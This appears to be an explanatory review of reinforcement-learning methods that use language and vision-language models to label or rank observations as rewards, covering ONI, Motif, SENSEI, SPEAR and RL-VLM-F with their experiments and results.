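The first method is a lookup table, which Zheng and colleagues call retrieval. The annotator marks each caption as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the reward is the stored label:

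$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t)=\begin{cases}H(c_t) & \text{if } c_t \text{ is in the table}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_t$ is the caption of observation $o_t$ and $H(c_t)$ is its label. This needs no reward model, but it works only for captions that match a labelled one exactly.

The second method trains a binary classifier on the same labels. The network estimates the probability $p_\phi(o_t)$ that the annotator would call the message helpful, and the agent receives

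$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t)=\mathbb{1}\big[p_\phi(o_t)>\eta\big],$$

with the threshold $\eta$ at 0.5. A message that nobody has labelled can now earn a reward if it resembles helpful ones.

The third method is Motif's ranking of pairs, which gives each message a score $r_\phi$. The reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t)=\mathbb{1}[z_t>\nu]\cdot z_t,\qquad z_t=\frac{r_\phi(o_t)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Motif computes the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the threshold $\nu$ from its fixed dataset. ONI's dataset grows during training, so Zheng and colleagues used a running mean and standard deviation over the agent's experience and set $\nu$ to 0. As a result, only messages that score above the average produce a reward.

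Messages about finding gold show how the three differ. Suppose the annotator has seen the messages for finding 3 and 300 gold pieces, but not the one for 301. The rewards might then be as follows, with invented scores for the ranking model.

| Method | 3 gold pieces | 300 gold pieces | 301 gold pieces, never labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier | 1 | 1 | probably 1 |
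| Ranking model | 0.5 | 2.0 | probably about 2.0 |

Only the ranking model can represent 300 gold pieces as better than 3. Zheng and colleagues tried using the classifier's probability directly as the reward, without the threshold, but got similar results because the network's outputs end up close to 0 or 1. Even a well-spread probability would measure the classifier's confidence that a message is helpful, which can be very high for three gold pieces.

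All three methods also divide the reward by the count, as Motif does. With the lookup table and the classifier, finds of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pieces of gold earn five full rewards because each produces a different message, while a single find of 300 earns only one.

The binary labels depend heavily on the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked for the positive label only when a message was extremely helpful, and counted neutral and lukewarm messages as unhelpful. They also supplied four worked examples, one of which labels "You hear someone counting money." as extremely helpful on the grounds that there must be treasure nearby. NetHack prints this message at random on levels with a sealed vault. The agent therefore gets a reward for a sound it did not cause, which points to gold it can seldom reach, although the count keeps the effect of this reward small.

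### Results on NetHack

Zheng and colleagues trained each version five times on the score task, the third- and fourth-level staircase tasks and the oracle task. The classifier matched Motif on all of them except the oracle task, where it still performed well. Agents trained on the task reward alone did reasonably well on the score task and failed completely on the other three. Motif's lead on the oracle task is hard to interpret. An agent can complete that task by hallucinating, so the lead could come from more hallucination as easily as from better play.

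The researchers also trained agents with no task reward and measured their experience level, dungeon depth, gold and the number of places they visited. The classifier beat Motif on three of these four measures, although Motif had a billion extra steps and data from score-trained players. ONI still relied on human guidance. Its prompt contains the same hint about maximising the score as Motif's, and the worked examples give the annotator the answers for a kill and for finding gold. The score still shapes the labels, although it no longer trains any agent on the sparse tasks.

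Ranking brought no significant gain over the classifier, despite its finer scale, and it was more fragile. In one variant, Zheng and colleagues stored each distinct caption only once before drawing pairs, and the agent failed to learn. They suspect that this left the most common messages with too few comparisons. The variant collected around 70,000 distinct captions, so the blank message, which accompanies most screens, would have appeared in roughly one pair in 35,000. If its score came out too high, it would also have raised the running mean, and real achievements could then have fallen below the threshold and earned no reward. The classifier still works when each caption is stored once because it can learn from a single label that the blank message is unhelpful, whereas a ranking model needs several comparisons.

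The classifier was consistently but only modestly better than the lookup table. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues discarded most of the labels before they reached the table. The lookup table still worked with a tenth of the labels, but its performance collapsed with a hundredth, which would be about 8,000 in a run with 810,000. The classifier did about as well as before. This is the clearest evidence in the study that fitting a reward model does more than save queries. The classifier had learned which kinds of message were helpful, so it could do without most of the individual labels.

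Running the annotator on four GPUs instead of one greatly increased the number of labelled captions, but performance on the score and oracle tasks did not change significantly either.

### Opposite goals

A much cruder reward did almost as well on these tasks. ELLM, an earlier method by Du and colleagues, has a language model propose goals and rewards the agent when the caption of an observation is close in meaning to a goal. Measuring closeness with a language model at every step would be far too slow for NetHack, so Zheng and colleagues built a cheap version called ELLM-BoW, for "bag of words". It looks up a stored vector for each word in a text, adds the vectors up, and compares the sum for the caption, $e(c_t)$, with the sum for the goal, $e(g)$:

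$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t)=\frac{1}{N(c_t)^3}\cdot\frac{e(c_t)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c_t)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}.$$

The first fraction is the usual division by the count. The second is the cosine of the angle between the two sums, which is close to 1 when the texts use similar words. ELLM-BoW closely tracked or matched Motif and ONI when the count was included, but its success rate was zero on all three tasks in the comparison when the count was removed.

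A sum of word vectors does not depend on word order. "Collect gold but do not kill monsters" contains the same words as "kill monsters but do not collect gold", so every caption would get the same reward under either goal. Zheng and colleagues tested this weakness with longer versions of the two goals, which differ in some words but both mention gold, combat and killing monsters. Under ELLM-BoW, the two resulting agents collected nearly the same amount of gold and killed nearly the same number of monsters. With the language model's labels, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

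Zheng and colleagues made the test easier for the language model by changing the worked examples in the prompt to fit each goal. Under the combat goal, for example, a dead goblin counted as helpful and five gold pieces did not. The annotator would probably have managed without this help, but the experiment doesn't show that. A better measure of similarity might also have distinguished the goals. They tried one that encodes whole sentences, but it slowed the system from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400.

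They attribute the success of the simple methods to all the tasks taking place very early in the game. At that stage, an agent sees only a small fraction of NetHack's messages and keeps seeing the same helpful ones, such as the message for finding a hidden passage. This fits the lookup table's results and the lack of benefit from extra GPUs. It would also explain why word matching works well, since "kill" and "gold" identify many of the good events on the first few levels.

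It is less convincing as an explanation of why ranking gained nothing. Large finds of gold are better than small ones on the first level too, and the score task rewards the difference. Ranking was also at a disadvantage because each query used two captions, so the annotator got through fewer queries. Dividing by the count also rewards variety much more than size, so a finer scale has less to add. Zheng and colleagues expect ranking to help where messages are more diverse, but testing this would require agents that survive deeper in the dungeon.

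### Annotator size

Before choosing the 8-billion-parameter annotator, Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. They found no significant difference between the two on the score or oracle tasks. But Klissarov and colleagues had found that larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents on the third-level staircase task.

The results most likely differ because the newer small model is good enough. An annotator needs some knowledge of the game to recognise that killing a newt is helpful, but once it has that knowledge, more parameters add little. The choice of tasks may also matter, since Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the staircase comparison. With five runs per model, they could also have missed small differences.

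With images, however, the choice of annotator still mattered in 2026. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several VLMs on 100 pairs of images per task, asking which image was closer to the goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, and GPT-4.1 nano did noticeably worse on most. Some small open models did very well on particular tasks. Phi-3.5-Vision reached 90% on milking a cow and shearing a sheep in Minecraft, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny reached 85% on fighting a spider, but neither was reliable across all tasks. For a single task, testing models on a hundred pairs may be a better way to choose an annotator than comparing their sizes.

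### Online labelling with images

Labelling during training has become the norm in simulated robotics. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* both start with exploration without labels, then alternate between querying a VLM, updating the reward model and training the policy. Both draw the images for each query uniformly at random from what the robot has seen. Labels are much denser than in NetHack because the robot takes far fewer steps.

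The start of training is harder with a robot arm than in NetHack. An untrained NetHack agent soon bumps into walls, finds doors and meets newts, which gives the annotator different events to tell apart, whereas a robot arm moving at random mostly touches nothing. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, early ratings were overwhelmingly "bad", and the reward model tended to predict "bad" for everything. The researchers fixed this by including examples of every rating in each training batch. They also recalculated the reward of all stored experience after each round of labels, which their training algorithms allow and PPO does not.

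The same study offers a second comparison between judging single items and judging pairs. Its VLM had 1,500 queries for 20 household tasks, or 75 per task. Ratings produced useful policies, while RL-VLM-F, a method in which the VLM compares pairs, nearly failed. The rating method also used a loss that tolerates wrong labels, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone. Still, as in ONI, a finer or relative judgment brought no advantage. Adding rating classes did not reliably help either. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, which either happens or doesn't, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open, while four were worse on both tasks.

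### Choosing what to label

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a better rule for choosing captions might make each label more useful. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed such a rule for robot tasks in *SPEAR*. They found that VLMs often decline to choose between two similar images, which wastes the query. In recordings of a drawer opening, five VLMs declined 61% of the time on average when the two frames were at most five steps apart, and only 61% of the choices they made were correct. When the frames were more than 30 steps apart, they declined 12% of the time and their choices were almost always correct.

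SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict the probability that the VLM will answer, and multiplies it by how much the reward model is expected to learn from the answer. On the drawer task, SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 queries, while RL-VLM-F, which picks pairs at random, needed 1,640. These queries produced 676 and 729 usable answers respectively, so most of the reduction in queries came from skipping questions that the VLM would not have answered.

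Wu and colleagues then compared selection rules, using a simulated annotator that declined to answer and made mistakes about as often as the real ones. The table gives the final success rates on the drawer task. These rates varied widely between runs.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 14% |
| Where the reward model is most uncertain | 21% |
| Where the annotator will probably answer | 70% |
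| Both combined | 81% |

Uncertainty alone is a poor guide because the reward model is often uncertain about exactly those pairs that the annotator can't tell apart either.

SPEAR still has the problem that ONI set out to solve. To get the arm near the drawer, Wu and colleagues first had the VLM write code for a rough reward based on measurable distances, then trained on that reward until progress stalled. After switching to the learned reward, they also mixed in random actions. The final success rate was 88% with both measures and about 25% with neither. A real robot trained with the full method learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball with 500 to 720 comparisons per task, while a person put the objects back after each attempt.

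Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, give a theoretical reason not to chase uncertainty for its own sake. They study a fixed dataset in which each label reveals the true reward, with no VLM involved. Under the assumption that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they prove that, with high probability, the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible one is at most

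$$\Gamma+\frac{2\alpha_b}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{*}}\big[\sigma_b(s,a)^2\big]} .$$

Here $\Gamma$ is an error from the dataset that labels can't reduce, $\sigma_b(s,a)$ is the reward model's uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$ after $b$ labels, and $\alpha_b$ sets the width of the confidence interval. The average runs over $d^{*}$, the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so uncertainty elsewhere doesn't enter the bound.

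Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy will visit, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from the current policy. They favour uncertain states from which the agent can reach the states that currently look most valuable. In their experiments, this performed nearly as well as full labelling while using few labels. ONI's newest-first stack is a rough version of the same idea, since it directs labels to the states the current policy visits. Early in training, though, these may be far from any that a good policy would visit.

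## SENSEI: a vision-language model ranks images by interest

Motif and ONI rely on the messages that NetHack prints about events, but a robot arm that pushes a block across a desk produces only images. SENSEI, which Sancaktar and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, keeps Motif's procedure but has a vision-language model choose the more interesting of two images instead of comparing messages. The agent then explores using the resulting reward, without a task reward. What it learns is meant to help with later tasks.

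### From pairs of frames to a reward model

The researchers tested SENSEI mainly in two simulated settings, Robodesk and MiniHack. Robodesk simulates a robot arm at a desk with buttons, a drawer, a sliding cabinet, two blocks and a ball. MiniHack is a toolkit for building small tasks from NetHack's dungeons, and the agent there sees a picture of the 5-by-5 patch of squares around it.

The labelled frames came from earlier agents that had explored without a task reward. In Robodesk these agents used Plan2Explore, a method that rewards an agent for reaching states where its predictions are uncertain. The researchers showed pairs of frames to versions of GPT-4, which answered with 0 or 1 to pick the more interesting frame, 2 if both were interesting, and 3 if it could not tell.

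In MiniHack, the prompt also stated in words which of the two agents was carrying a key. The reward model received a yes-or-no input for whether the agent had picked something up. So the MiniHack reward depends partly on text, as Motif's does.

The reward model is a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by a few ordinary layers that output one number. The researchers used 100,000 pairs for each MiniHack task and up to 200,000 for Robodesk. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU. They tried 18 combinations of settings and kept the network with the lowest loss on held-out pairs.

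GPT-4o labelled all the MiniHack pairs at \$0.002 each, or about \$200 per task. Robodesk cost \$1,200 because Sancaktar and colleagues labelled every pair twice, from two camera angles. They used GPT-4 Turbo for one camera, at \$800, and GPT-4o for the other, at half the price. They then discarded every pair on which the two labels differed, which left 139,409 pairs at a cost of about 0.9 cents per remaining pair.

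GPT-4 labels all the frames before the new agent takes its first step, and from then on all the feedback comes from the small network. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the annotator's role when, in a summary for lay readers, they compare it to an "artificial caregiver" that gives feedback as the agent interacts with its environment. If the agent reaches a situation unlike anything in the labelled frames, nothing corrects the network's estimate, whereas ONI would send the new event to its annotator.

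### A world model that predicts interest

Distillation saves less money here than in NetHack. An exploration run in Robodesk lasts a million steps, so querying GPT-4 at every step would cost \$2,000 at \$0.002 per query. Distillation is needed mainly because most of the training takes place on imagined steps, which have no images to send to GPT-4.

SENSEI builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a network called a world model to predict what will follow from an action. The world model compresses what the agent has seen into an internal state, which consists of a memory of the past and a random part that represents what the memory doesn't determine. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the next state. By repeating this step, it can continue a sequence without the environment, and the policy learns from these imagined sequences. For every new step in the environment, training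 replays about 512 stored steps, and the model generates continuations from them.

The reward model needs a camera image, so it can't score a state imagined by the world model. The researchers therefore gave the world model an extra output, $\hat r^{\text{sem}}_t$, and trained it on real experience to predict the reward model's score from the internal state. Turning each imagined state back into an image and scoring that would have been slow. Imagined images can also be blurred or contain things that aren't there, and the reward model was fitted only to clean frames.

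GPT-4's judgement is thus distilled twice, first into the reward model and then into the world model. This lets the agent estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it, but any errors in the second fit add to those in the first. The researchers also stopped the semantic reward from influencing the rest of the world model, so that the model would learn to predict boring events as well as interesting ones.

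The second reward is Plan2Explore's uncertainty bonus, $r^{\text{dis}}_t$. Eight small networks each predict the next internal state, and the bonus increases as their predictions differ more. The networks make similar predictions in familiar situations because they have learned from the same examples, but they extrapolate differently in unfamiliar ones. If an outcome is random, they all eventually predict the same average, so the agent can't keep getting the bonus from noise.

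SENSEI runs at about 7.5 steps a second on one A100 GPU, and a million steps take about 37 hours. This is thousands of times slower than ONI, so a SENSEI agent has to learn far more from each step.

### Switching between interesting and unfamiliar states

SENSEI combines the two rewards with weights that depend on how interesting the current state is:

$$r^{\text{expl}}_t=\begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{go}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}}_t+\beta_{\text{go}}\,r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t<Q_k\\[2pt] \alpha_{\text{explore}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}}_t+\beta_{\text{explore}}\,r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t\ge Q_k .\end{cases}$$

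Here $Q_k$ is the $k$-quantile of the predicted semantic rewards, so with $k=0.75$, a quarter of the states score above it. The table gives the weights from the main experiments.

| Setting | $k$ | Below the threshold: interest, uncertainty | Above the threshold: interest, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodesk | 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |
| KeyRoom (MiniHack) | 0.90 | 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 1 |
| KeyChest (MiniHack) | 0.90 | 1, 0.05 | 0.25, 1 |

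In dull states, the agent earns reward almost entirely for moving towards something interesting. Once it gets there, it earns reward mostly for trying things whose outcome it can't predict. For example, an arm that has reached the drawer gains more from pulling it in a new way than from staying where it is. In a Bluesky thread, Sancaktar (2025) calls this an adaptive go-explore strategy.

The threshold changes during training because the researchers recomputed the quantile for each batch of experience and kept a running average. As the agent spends more time at the drawer, its typical state becomes more interesting and the threshold rises, until being near the drawer is no longer enough to exceed it.

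Suppose the rule's threshold in Robodesk is 1.0, an invented figure. Just below it the agent receives almost 1.0 per step, and just above it 0.1 plus the uncertainty bonus, so crossing the threshold increases the reward only if the bonus exceeds 0.9. An agent that knows an interesting state thoroughly may therefore get its highest reward by staying slightly below the threshold. The moving quantile should prevent this from lasting, because the threshold would fall if most of the agent's experience were just under it.

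Switching worked better than a plain weighted sum. Sancaktar and colleagues tried six pairs of fixed weights in Robodesk, and none did consistently as well. When the semantic reward had a large weight, the agent spent most of its time on the drawer, the buttons and one of the blocks. All four switching configurations they tested avoided this and did at least as well as Plan2Explore. Switching adds settings to choose, but performance depends less on them than on the fixed weights.

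### Keys, doors and a chest

In the first MiniHack task, KeyRoom, the agent has to find a key in a room of 15 by 15 squares, unlock the door to a smaller room and leave by the staircase inside. In the second, KeyChest, which the researchers designed, a corridor leads to several rooms, one of which contains a key and another a chest. The agent picks up the key automatically by stepping on it. Opening the chest with the key completes the task and ends the episode.

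In the example episodes that Sancaktar and colleagues published, the semantic reward jumps just before the agent picks up the key, and rises again when the agent has the key and stands at the door or chest. Both tasks depend on these steps. Like Motif's reward for opening a door, the first jump comes before the agent has achieved anything.

The agents explored for 500,000 steps without receiving the task reward. SENSEI picked up the key, opened the door and reached the chest with the key more often than Plan2Explore. It also completed both tasks more often.

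The researchers then removed the uncertainty bonus, leaving only the semantic reward. In KeyRoom the agent still often picked up the key, but it didn't explore the room well enough afterwards to find the door. In KeyChest it often carried the key to the chest and hovered there without opening it. Standing at the chest with a key earned a high semantic reward, and opening the chest would have ended the episode and stopped that reward.

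GPT-4's labels were reasonable here, since a frame that shows an agent with a key next to a chest is more interesting than nearly any other frame in the game. The problem is that the agent gets the reward again at every step it stays there. Motif limits such repetition by counting messages, but camera images seldom repeat exactly, so SENSEI has nothing comparable to count. Its uncertainty bonus has a similar effect, because standing by the chest soon becomes predictable while opening it is still new. The effect is temporary, since an agent that has opened the chest often enough can predict that too. This may matter little for an exploration phase that ends after 500,000 steps, but the semantic reward would be a poor substitute for the task reward in the long run.

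### Learning the task afterwards

To test whether the exploration was useful, Sancaktar and colleagues took the world models from those 500,000 steps and trained a new policy on the task reward with DreamerV3. Agents that started from SENSEI's world model learned both MiniHack tasks faster than agents that started from Plan2Explore's or from scratch. Plan2Explore's world model didn't consistently beat starting from scratch. SENSEI's world model probably helped more because SENSEI had opened more doors and chests, which gave the model more examples of what happens when they are opened.

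PPO, the algorithm that trained Motif's agents, took more than 20 million steps to solve KeyRoom reliably, and the researchers estimate SENSEI's advantage at roughly a factor of 100. That ratio probably leaves out SENSEI's 500,000 steps of exploration, because 20 million is only 40 times that number. It also leaves out the steps earlier agents took to collect the labelled frames. PPO has no world model, so part of the gap would remain even without a semantic reward. The comparison with DreamerV3 trained from scratch is more informative, because the two agents differ only in whether they explored first.

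The researchers later added three Robodesk tasks: opening the drawer, pushing the upright block off the table and lifting the ball. Sancaktar says the agent needs fewer steps to learn a task after exploring with SENSEI than after exploring with Plan2Explore.

### A robot arm with nothing to do

In Robodesk, the agents explored for a million steps, and the researchers counted how often each object moved. They compared SENSEI with Plan2Explore and random network distillation (RND), the novelty bonus that also served as a baseline for Motif. On average, SENSEI interacted with most objects more often than either baseline did.

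Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm. Many arm positions are hard to predict before the robot has tried them, so it can easily earn the uncertainty bonus without touching anything. RND mostly moved the arm around the middle of the desk and hit the buttons, which are close to where the arm starts. RND also trained with PPO, without a world model, so its result reflects a weaker learning algorithm as well as a different reward.

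The pure semantic reward failed here much as it did in MiniHack. The agent handled the drawer, the buttons and the flat block but neglected the cabinet, the upright block and the ball, which are further from the arm's starting position. Once it had found interesting objects nearby, the reward gave it no incentive to look for others.

Counting movements is a crude measure because an object the arm knocks over counts as much as one it picks up. The researchers also recorded how often the agents completed Robodesk's built-in tasks, and SENSEI completed most of them more often than Plan2Explore did. But some of these successes mean little. Plan2Explore often opened the sliding cabinet fully just by stretching the arm against it. The bin is barely visible to the camera, and objects that ended up in it had usually fallen there by chance. Each method was run only three times, so small differences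 between objects are also weak evidence.

SENSEI's advantage over Plan2Explore also doesn't show that it would beat every novelty reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in DreamerV3. The rewards came from three families (curiosity, entropy and competency), none of which uses a language model's judgement. Disagreement between networks, the bonus in Plan2Explore and SENSEI, was among the best when the agents controlled simulated bodies and received joint positions as input. The ranking changed in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent sees images and has to gather resources and make tools. There, a simple reward for prediction errors did very well. Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over all of training, gave the best transfer to tasks of this kind.

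MiniHack, with its keys and chests, is more like Craftax than like controlling a simulated body, so Plan2Explore may not be the strongest baseline there. The same result suggests that SENSEI could be improved with a bonus that depends on what has already happened in the episode. Such a bonus would discourage hovering more directly than disagreement does, and would be more like Motif's count.

### What the camera hides

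Robodesk's standard camera looks down from above, and the arm often blocks its view. Sancaktar and colleagues moved the camera to the right-hand side of the desk, which usually kept the objects visible but gave a poorer view of the lights that the buttons switch on. Some events were still hard to judge from there, so they added a second camera on the left, whose images went to the annotator but not to the policy or the reward model.

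The two labels agreed on 69.7% of the pairs. A rough calculation shows how reliable that makes them. Assume that every pair has one correct answer and one wrong one, and that each label is correct with probability $p$, independently of the other. Then

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.697,\qquad p\approx 0.81 .$$

A single label would be right with probability $p$, about 81%. When both labels agree, the probability that they are right is $p^2/0.697$, or about 95%. The real figure is probably lower, because two GPT-4 models that receive the same prompt are likely to share some mistakes. Occlusion can't account for all the disagreement, since a different model labelled each camera's images.

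Requiring agreement had mixed effects. The agent interacted more with the drawer, which the left camera shows more clearly, when it was trained with labels from both cameras. Using labels from the right camera alone led to more interaction with the ball and the blocks, which usually start on that side. The single-camera version also kept all 200,000 pairs, so the extra data may explain part of its advantage.

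A still frame also can't show whether a block is moving. The researchers suggest labelling short videos instead. This would help with hidden objects too, since an object hidden in one frame may be visible in the next.

In MiniHack, the annotator, GPT-4, sometimes mistook the staircase by which the hero had entered for the exit, which would have rewarded the agent for returning to its starting point. The researchers replaced every entrance staircase with plain floor. GPT-4 also refused some images for violating its content rules, perhaps because the default hero wears a horned helmet that might look demonic, so the researchers redrew all the heroes as tourists in Hawaiian shirts and straw hats. Both fixes were easy because the researchers controlled the game's graphics. On a real robot, they would have had to change the prompt or the annotator.

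### How much of the reward people still designed

The Robodesk prompt lists what GPT-4 should find interesting: a robot that holds an object, pushes something, presses a button or opens the drawer, or an interesting arrangement of objects such as a stack. It also lists what is dull, including "just stretching your arm without interactions", which Plan2Explore spent most of its time doing. The MiniHack prompt describes finding and collecting items and exploring new rooms as crucial. With instructions like these, the annotator relies less on common sense about the world and more on recognising listed events in images. This is still useful because the reward works from images and the designers don't have to program a detector for each event.

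The researchers did program such a detector, an "oracle" that reads the exact positions and speeds of objects from the simulator. It treats a state as interesting if an object is moving, the drawer is open, the blocks are stacked, or the gripper is very close to a handle or a block. A rolling ball counts only if the gripper is near it, because the simulated ball rolls without friction. These conditions cover nearly all the tasks in Robodesk.

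Sancaktar and colleagues also used the oracle to help choose the 200,000 pairs that GPT-4 labelled, so that they included enough contrasts between interesting and uninteresting frames. This removed most of the uninformative pairs. SPEAR's results suggest that such selection can make a large difference.

The researchers believe that labelling more random pairs would make the filter unnecessary. This is plausible but could be expensive. If 5% of the frames were interesting (an invented figure), only 9.5% of random pairs would contain one interesting frame and one dull one. Collecting 200,000 such pairs would require labelling about 2.1 million random pairs. At two labels per pair, that would cost over \$12,000 instead of \$1,200.

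To address the concern about the prompt, the researchers tested a version called SENSEI General. GPT-4o first looked at one picture of the desk, described it and listed behaviour worth exploring, including grasping and moving objects, pressing buttons and stacking. The researchers then began every comparison prompt with this answer instead of their own description. The general version interacted with the objects about as often as the original and more often than Plan2Explore or RND. In three example episodes, the two versions' rewards rose at much the same moments.

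So SENSEI did not need the designers' list of interesting events, at least for a desk full of toys, where GPT-4o could guess the purpose from one picture. The experiment is weaker evidence about the filter, because both versions used labels for the same Plan2Explore dataset. The general version therefore presumably benefited from the pairs that the oracle had selected. It is still unknown whether SENSEI would do as well with a general prompt and random pairs.

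### The oracle as annotator

In another experiment, the oracle labelled the pairs instead of GPT-4. The rest of the method stayed the same, including fitting a reward model to images. The agent trained with the oracle's labels interacted with objects more than agents trained with either set of GPT-4 labels. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels are much noisier than the oracle's and that SENSEI will improve as VLMs do.

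The experiment suggests that the annotator, rather than the small network or the policy, limited the result. But the success metric also favored the oracle. The oracle labels a state interesting when something moves, and the researchers measured success by how often things move. A better VLM with different criteria for interest might rank a careful stack of blocks above constant shoving, which could lead to a lower score.

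The researchers also used the oracle to isolate the effect of the first dataset. When it labelled frames from Plan2Explore, the new agent concentrated on the sliding cabinet and the upright block, the objects that an outstretched arm tends to hit. The researchers then had the oracle label frames from CEE-US, an exploration method that receives the exact positions of the objects and had produced more complex interactions. This time the agent paid more attention to the ball, the flat block and the drawer. The oracle applied the same rules in both cases, so the difference must have come from the frames.

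A reward model can hardly learn to value an event that never appears in its data. If no frame shows a lifted ball, the labels cannot teach the model to reward lifting it, however good the annotator is. SENSEI therefore tends to reinforce the earlier agent's behavior, although the uncertainty bonus gives it some chance of trying something different.

### A second round of labels

One remedy is to label frames from a SENSEI agent and fit a new reward model to them. Sancaktar and colleagues tried this in the video game *Pokémon Red*, where the player trains creatures and wins badges by defeating gym leaders. The second reward model scored a gym and a museum differently, which the first had not done. Its reward also fell during a battle as poison weakened the player's creature, and rose sharply after the player defeated another trainer. Agents from the first round had presumably got further into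 the game and so supplied more frames in which such differences mattered.

For these experiments, the researchers used the general prompt, added a task reward, and compared SENSEI with Plan2Explore and with DreamerV3 trained on the task reward alone. Sancaktar reports that only SENSEI won the first gym badge within two million steps. This is the longest chain of events SENSEI has completed, since the player has to cross nine sections of the map before reaching the gym. *Pokémon Red* is also a favorable test for the annotator, because a language model's training text must include many guides to the game and would include less about a factory or a laboratory.

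Other researchers have used VLMs to guide exploration without a reward model. In *Curriculum-Based Multi-Tier Semantic Exploration via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent has a special action that sends its current camera image to GPT-4o, which returns a score between −1 and 1 for how promising the scene is. The method rounds this score to one of three levels to make the reward more stable. The agent decides when to query GPT-4o, which reduces the number of queries, but it gets no semantic reward between them.

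A VLM can also propose goals for a robot instead of judging what the robot has done. Lee, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, point out that it is hard to tell whether a proposed change is physically possible or would teach the robot anything. SENSEI's annotator avoids this problem because it only labels frames of things that happened in the simulator, but for the same reason it can't suggest anything the earlier agents never did.

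## RL-VLM-F: comparing images against a stated task

SENSEI's annotator chose the more interesting of two images, whatever task might come later. A year earlier, *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave a VLM two images and a description of a task, such as folding a cloth diagonally, and asked which image came closer to the goal. The agent then trained only on a reward fitted to these answers. In Motif and SENSEI, a task reward can correct a poor semantic reward, but RL-VLM-F has no separate task reward, so a consistent mistake in the labels changes what the agent learns to do.

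### The loop

Wang and colleagues started from PEBBLE, a method for learning from comparisons made by people, and replaced the people with a VLM. Training follows these steps.

1. The agent explores for a short time without labels, earning a reward for reaching varied states.
2. The system stores every image the agent sees.
3. At regular intervals, it draws pairs at random from the stored images and sends them to the VLM. For the robot-arm tasks, this meant 40 pairs every 4,000 steps.
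4. The reward model trains on all the labels so far, with the Bradley–Terry loss.
5. The new reward model recalculates the reward of all stored experience.
6. The policy goes on training, and the loop returns to step 2.

Step 5 matters because the training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), reuses old experience. Without relabelling, the same drawer position could have different rewards depending on when the agent had been there.

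Each comparison takes two queries. In the first, the VLM describes what each image shows and whether the two differ in terms of achieving the goal. In the second, it receives its own answer and outputs a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if that answer is uncertain or there is no difference. Only the goal description changes between tasks. Merging the two queries into one lowered success on three of the four tasks tested.

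RL-VLM-F discards all pairs labelled −1, whereas Motif counts such a pair as half a win for each side. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling as RL-VLM-F to a fixed set of robot recordings and also discards these pairs.

The researchers simplified the scenes for the annotator. They moved the camera so that the target object was near the centre of the image, started the gripper close to the object, and made the robot transparent so that it couldn't block the view. The policy received the objects' exact positions from the simulator, so only the reward model relied on camera images.

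### Results on seven tasks

| Task | Goal | Annotator | Maximum number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | Gemini Pro | 10,000 |
| Open Drawer | pull a drawer open | Gemini Pro | 20,000 |
| Soccer | push a ball into a goal | Gemini Pro | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | sweep a cube into a hole | Gemini Pro | 20,000 |
| Fold Cloth | fold a cloth diagonally | GPT-4V | 500 |
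| Straighten Rope | straighten a rope | Gemini Pro | 12,000 |
| Pass Water | move a glass of water without spilling | Gemini Pro | 12,000 |

Gemini Pro did poorly on the cloth, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V there, and OpenAI's quota kept the number of comparisons small.

RL-VLM-F did better than every other method that used only images and a task description. One of these had the VLM score single images from 0 to 1 and fitted a reward model to the scores. With the same number of queries, it did worse than RL-VLM-F on all seven tasks. On the drawer task, its reward stayed at zero throughout an expert demonstration. The researchers' explanation is that most training images had scored 0, so the network kept its error low by predicting 0 everywhere.

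The reward learned from comparisons followed the expert's progress much better, although it was noisy and had many small dips. It was highest at the point of greatest progress on the drawer and soccer tasks, but not on Sweep Into. Like SENSEI's semantic reward, it is given again at every step the agent stays in a good state. This does less harm than in SENSEI, where the agent hovered in front of an unopened chest. In RL-VLM-F the best-ranked state should be the goal itself, so an agent that stays there has completed the task.

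To find out how much the VLM's mistakes hurt performance, Wang and colleagues ran the same loop with preferences computed from each benchmark's own reward function. RL-VLM-F matched or beat this version on every task except Fold Cloth. It did better on Sweep Into, probably because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which an arm can sweep into the hole without grasping. The VLM's task description was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". That wording helps a good deal because it specifies how to measure progress as well as the goal.

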